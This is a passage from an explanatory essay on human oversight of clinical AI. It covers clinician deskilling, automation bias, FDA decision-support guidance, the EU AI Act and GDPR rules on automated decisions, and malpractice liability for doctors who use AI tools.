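*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (2026), by Yusuf Yesil, a physician who writes about medical AI, describes a review of 12 studies of deployed clinical AI. Nearly all the studies had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. The article's title is a much stronger claim than this finding supports, because the review counted what the studies reported, and a paper about launching a tool may have no reason to describe later oversight.

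The audit calculation also applies here: up to about 22% of all deployments could have such oversight, even if the 12 studies were a random sample of deployments and had reported everything. (The 3/n shortcut gives 25% because it is less exact for small samples.) The count is better evidence of poor reporting than of how many hospitals have stopped monitoring their software. Poor reporting is still a problem, because other hospitals can't copy a monitoring scheme that nobody has described.

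### Losing the skill to supervise

People who audit an automated system or take over in an emergency need to be able to do the task themselves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice they need. Her examples came from industrial plants, where engineers automated the routine work and left operators to watch for faults and take over when they occurred. But people lose skills they don't use, and they are bad at watching for rare events. An operator who has to take over may be out of practice, in a situation that is harder than normal because the automation has just failed.

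Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant can rely on skills from their years of manual work, but the next generation won't have those skills. More reliable automation gives them fewer chances to learn. In medicine, this would mean that the first specialists to audit an autonomous tool will probably be better at it than any who come later.

The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. It compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in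 the three months after.

| Colonoscopies | Number | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points in colonoscopies without AI is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the result. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to the software became less attentive without it.

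Critics have offered other explanations. The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been busier. The last row of the table supports this objection, because doctors using the software found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had found unaided a few months before. Software that marks growths should raise detection, so the workload or the patients had probably changed as well.

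Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have formed a habit of waiting for the software's marks, which they could perhaps drop after a few weeks without the software. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but the difference matters for a hospital that has to suspend a tool at short notice.

Later work hasn't settled the question. *Enhancing Physician Resilience* warns that delegating complex reasoning to AI may contribute to deskilling, but presents no new data. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* still asks researchers to measure deskilling alongside accuracy. A convincing study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software for a year, then test both groups without it on similar patients.

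Even if the software caused the whole 6-point fall, it could still be worth using. If detection rose by 6 points with the software on and fell by 6 with it off, overall detection would fall only if doctors worked without it in more than half of their colonoscopies. This calculation leaves out doctors' ability to notice what the software misses, which would probably decline too.

A fully autonomous tool is a harder case because clinicians may stop doing the task altogether. One remedy is to use the audit to keep them in practice. Graders could read a random sample of retinal photographs without seeing the software's results, which would also protect the audit from automation bias. If ten graders shared 3,000 photographs a year, each would read 300, or about six a week. Nobody has tested whether that is enough to keep them competent.

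## What do regulators and courts expect of the reviewing clinician?

Hospitals often have a legal reason to keep a clinician in the process, even when her review adds work or catches few errors. In the United States and the European Union, software that advises a clinician can avoid some of the rules for software that decides by itself. The exemption usually depends on whether she can judge the advice.

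### When decision support is not a medical device

The FDA regulates medical devices in the United States, including a lot of software. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support from the legal definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the exclusion covers only software functions that meet all four of these conditions:

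- The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as an ECG machine.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- Its purpose includes letting her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it when she makes a decision about a patient.

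The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language which data the software needs and how they built and tested the algorithm, so that clinicians can review its output independently. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing data. But the condition depends on the developer's intent, so a tool could meet it even if busy clinicians never open the explanation. In the experiment with biased models, even clinicians who saw explanations were misled.

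*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), an FDA presentation, gives examples of software that the agency does and does not consider a medical device. The table combines some of them with others from the guidance.

| What the software does | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warns a doctor about a known drug interaction | Not a device, if she can review the basis | Gives a professional information to consider |
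| Predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Gives a single output but meets the other conditions |
| Predicts the same events for the next 24 hours | Device | Too urgent for independent review |
| Alerts staff to possible sepsis | Device | Gives a specific, urgent warning |
| Marks abnormalities on a scan | Device | Analyses an image |
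| Gives treatment recommendations to patients | Device | Does not advise a professional |

Asking a clinician to confirm the result doesn't make a tool exempt. Mammography software is a device even if two radiologists read every image, while a drug-interaction checker can be exempt even though it runs without any input. Software that places orders by itself would not qualify for the exclusion, because it replaces the clinician's judgment instead of supporting it. The exclusion therefore favours advice over autonomous decisions, whether the predictions are semiautomated or fully automated.

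Device status doesn't rule out autonomy either, since IDx-DR and UpDoc both reached patients as devices.

### Automation bias and urgent decisions

The FDA considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when it judges whether independent review is possible. It says that automation bias can cause both commission and omission errors, and that the bias increases in urgent situations because users don't have time to consider other information.

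The guidance cites a 2004 aerospace conference paper for its claim that time pressure makes people rely more on automation. The clinical evidence is less clear. In the experiment with pathologists, time pressure increased reliance on the AI but not the number of negative consultations. The FDA's rule on urgent decisions doesn't depend on this claim, because a doctor with two minutes to act can't examine how a developer validated an algorithm.

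The FDA issued its current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from three weeks earlier. Faruq and Deoras explain that the agency used to consider urgency when assessing whether software merely supports a professional, but now considers it only as part of independent review. The change makes little difference to a sepsis alert, which remains a device.

The other, more important change is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Such software still fails the legal test. One example is a tool that recommends a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. Developers no longer have to add poor alternatives just to make a list, but the clinician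 has nothing to compare the recommendation with, and the developer may be the first to judge that no other option is appropriate.

FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January revision as a way to cut unnecessary regulation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that the revision does not fundamentally loosen regulation, because many existing policies remain. The guidance isn't binding, and the FDA could change its enforcement policy without a new law.

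### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union regulates medical AI through its medical device rules and the AI Act. The act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale.

Article 14 of the act, as currently published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names.

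Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a clinician to review each diagnosis. It generally requires two competent people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, but it has no equivalent rule for medicine. Autonomous retinal software could probably comply if staff monitored its performance and had the power to reverse its results and switch it off.

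Awareness of automation bias may do little to prevent it. Faulty advice from a language model still misled physicians trained in AI literacy. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on developers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a developer can warn radiologists not to trust the software too much, but the hospital decides how many images they must read per hour. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

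The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act, also weakened the Act's general training duty. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), organisations must support their staff in developing AI literacy but no longer have to ensure that they achieve it. Article 26 of the AI Act separately requires hospitals and other users of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

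Hospitals have some time to prepare. The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028, and the law firm CMS confirms that these products include medical devices. For standalone high-risk systems, the duties apply from 2 December 2027. That earlier date could matter to some hospitals, because the act's list of standalone uses includes emergency patient triage.

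The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. The Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit specific AI Act duties where product law gives equal protection. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced* describes a separate December 2025 proposal that would make the medical device rules the main regime for AI-enabled devices.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that lawmakers have already moved machinery to Section B of the act's first annex. Only a few of the act's articles apply to products in that section, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and Article 14 isn't among them. If medical devices moved there too, any duty to guard against automation bias would have to come from device law.

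### When a doctor's signature may not count

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to medical software. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

The right not to be subject to a solely automated decision has exceptions. If the decision uses health data, it generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest. A patient who consents can still ask for human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

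*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* (van Kolfschooten, 2024) distinguishes three levels of automation in medical decisions and considers whether Article 22 applies to each.

| Level | Example | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Assisting | Software classifies a skin lesion, and a doctor examines the image and decides | Doubtful, and depends on the doctor's real influence |
| Partly automated | Software classifies images and shows a doctor only the borderline ones | Unsettled |
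| Fully automated | An AI insulin system chooses and delivers the dose | Probably, unless an exception applies |

These levels describe who decides, so a fully automated risk score counts as assisting.

The partly automated example is a form of deferral in which doctors see only some patients' images. The right belongs to each person, so a doctor's review of one patient's borderline image shouldn't remove another patient's protection. On that reading, the same tool could make solely automated decisions about some patients but not others.

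The most important ruling so far is about credit. SCHUFA, a German company, scores people on how likely they are to repay a loan, and banks use the scores when deciding whether to lend. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score could be an automated decision, even though the bank made the final choice. The evidence showed that a low score nearly always led to a refusal.

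By analogy, a court could treat a medical tool's output as the decision if clinicians almost always followed it. Van Kolfschooten thinks the ruling makes this broader reading possible, but notes that clinicians don't necessarily follow advice blindly. Courts would probably have to decide case by case whether clinicians' involvement is enough.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, says that human involvement must be meaningful, so the reviewer must be competent and able to change the decision. A clerk who can only forward a result would fail this test, and a doctor who can change results but approves 200 of them in ten minutes probably should too.

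How often a reviewer agrees with the software is, by itself, poor evidence that the review works. If a tool is wrong in 2% of cases, a perfect reviewer agrees with it 98% of the time, while someone who approves everything agrees 100% of the time. A hospital could provide better evidence by recording how long reviews take and giving reviewers test cases with known errors. The share of these errors that reviewers catch, d in the review formula, would show whether the review has any effect.

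Article 22 also gives hospitals an incentive to involve a clinician even if she catches few errors. If she takes a meaningful part in the decision, it is no longer solely automated and the patient loses the additional rights. Van Kolfschooten warns that a clinician at the end of the process may offer little protection against harmful decisions and may even legitimise them.

The right to human intervention has limits. It doesn't entitle a patient to have a human decide instead of the software, and it may come too late if a surgical robot has already made the wrong cut. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that they are still under negotiation.

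### Who answers for a wrong decision

Neither the FDA's test nor Article 14 determines who must compensate a patient. In an American malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the professional standard and caused harm. A doctor risks liability for following wrong advice that a reasonable colleague would have rejected, or for overriding right advice that a reasonable colleague would have accepted.

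In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen concluded that standard care is the legally safest choice for the doctor, whatever the software recommends. If the software correctly recommends an unusually high dose but the doctor gives the standard one, the doctor will probably escape liability even if the patient does worse as a result. The law may therefore encourage doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. This could change if following such software became part of standard care.

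Ordinary people don't seem to judge doctors in quite this way. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. AI software had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Accepting a recommendation of standard care reduced the doctor's risk of liability, but rejecting a recommendation of nonstandard care and giving standard care instead did not offer similar protection.

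In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues had 1,334 mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist hadn't used AI, and 73% did when the AI had found the bleed. When the AI had missed it too, 50% sided with the patient, but the difference from the no-AI figure could be due to chance. The results for lung cancer followed the same pattern.

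A radiologist who overrides a correct AI warning about a bleed may look more negligent than one who misses the same bleed without AI. To avoid this, she might order further tests whenever the software flags something, which would add false alarms and work. Systems that make her record her own answer before she sees the AI's advice also create a record of any disagreement, which a patient's lawyer could find.

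Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the software raised false alarms. In the brain-bleed case, 73% sided with the patient without that information and 49% with it. So a hospital that has measured its tool's positive predictive value may be able to help a radiologist explain why she dismissed a flag.

Both experiments used short written cases, and participants gave individual opinions without hearing rival experts or deliberating as a jury. The results show how people react to AI advice, but not how often patients would win in court.

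Court rulings give little guidance. Mello and Guha reviewed American case law for *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024) and found so few decisions on AI that they had to rely largely on cases about older software. Many malpractice claims also end in settlements, which set no precedent.

Besides the clinician, a patient might sue the hospital for choosing or maintaining a tool badly, or the developer for a defective product. A new EU product liability directive, which member states must apply to products sold from December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require patients to prove that the manufacturer was negligent. More responsibility falls on the developer when a tool is autonomous, because no clinician has approved the result. Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company behind IDx-DR, has argued that makers of autonomous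 AI should accept liability for its diagnoses.

### Responsibility or blame

UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports on a commentary by two physicians, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who argue that AI can't take over a doctor's responsibility for treatment decisions. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But choosing a treatment also means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and the technically correct answer may not suit the patient's goals or circumstances. They argue that someone has to be accountable for that choice, and that a clinician who will be held accountable weighs the options differently from an AI system that faces no consequences.

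In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator closest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A clinician who has to approve hundreds of results a day could easily end up in this position.

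If a tool makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases and a careful reviewer catches half of them, she still signs off on the other 10. The legal standard is what a reasonable clinician would have done, so evidence that most experts miss such errors, as in the mammography experiment, should help her defence. But a juror who already knows where the cancer is may find it hard to believe that a competent reader could have missed it.

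Parsons and Rodman's own argument doesn't support holding a clinician responsible for everything she signs. They write that ownership "is real only when the clinician still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in the outcome. A doctor discussing a risky operation with her patient meets that condition, unlike one who has three seconds to approve a result.

The alternative is to give institutions more of the responsibility. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* endorses researcher Ben Green's proposal that organisations be required to justify and evaluate an AI system, then submit it for democratic review and approval. Hospital managers might have to show that clinicians can catch the tool's errors in the time available before counting clinician review as a safeguard. Clinicians would still be responsible for their own decisions, including careless overrides, while the hospital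 and the developer would be responsible for errors that clinicians had no realistic chance of noticing.
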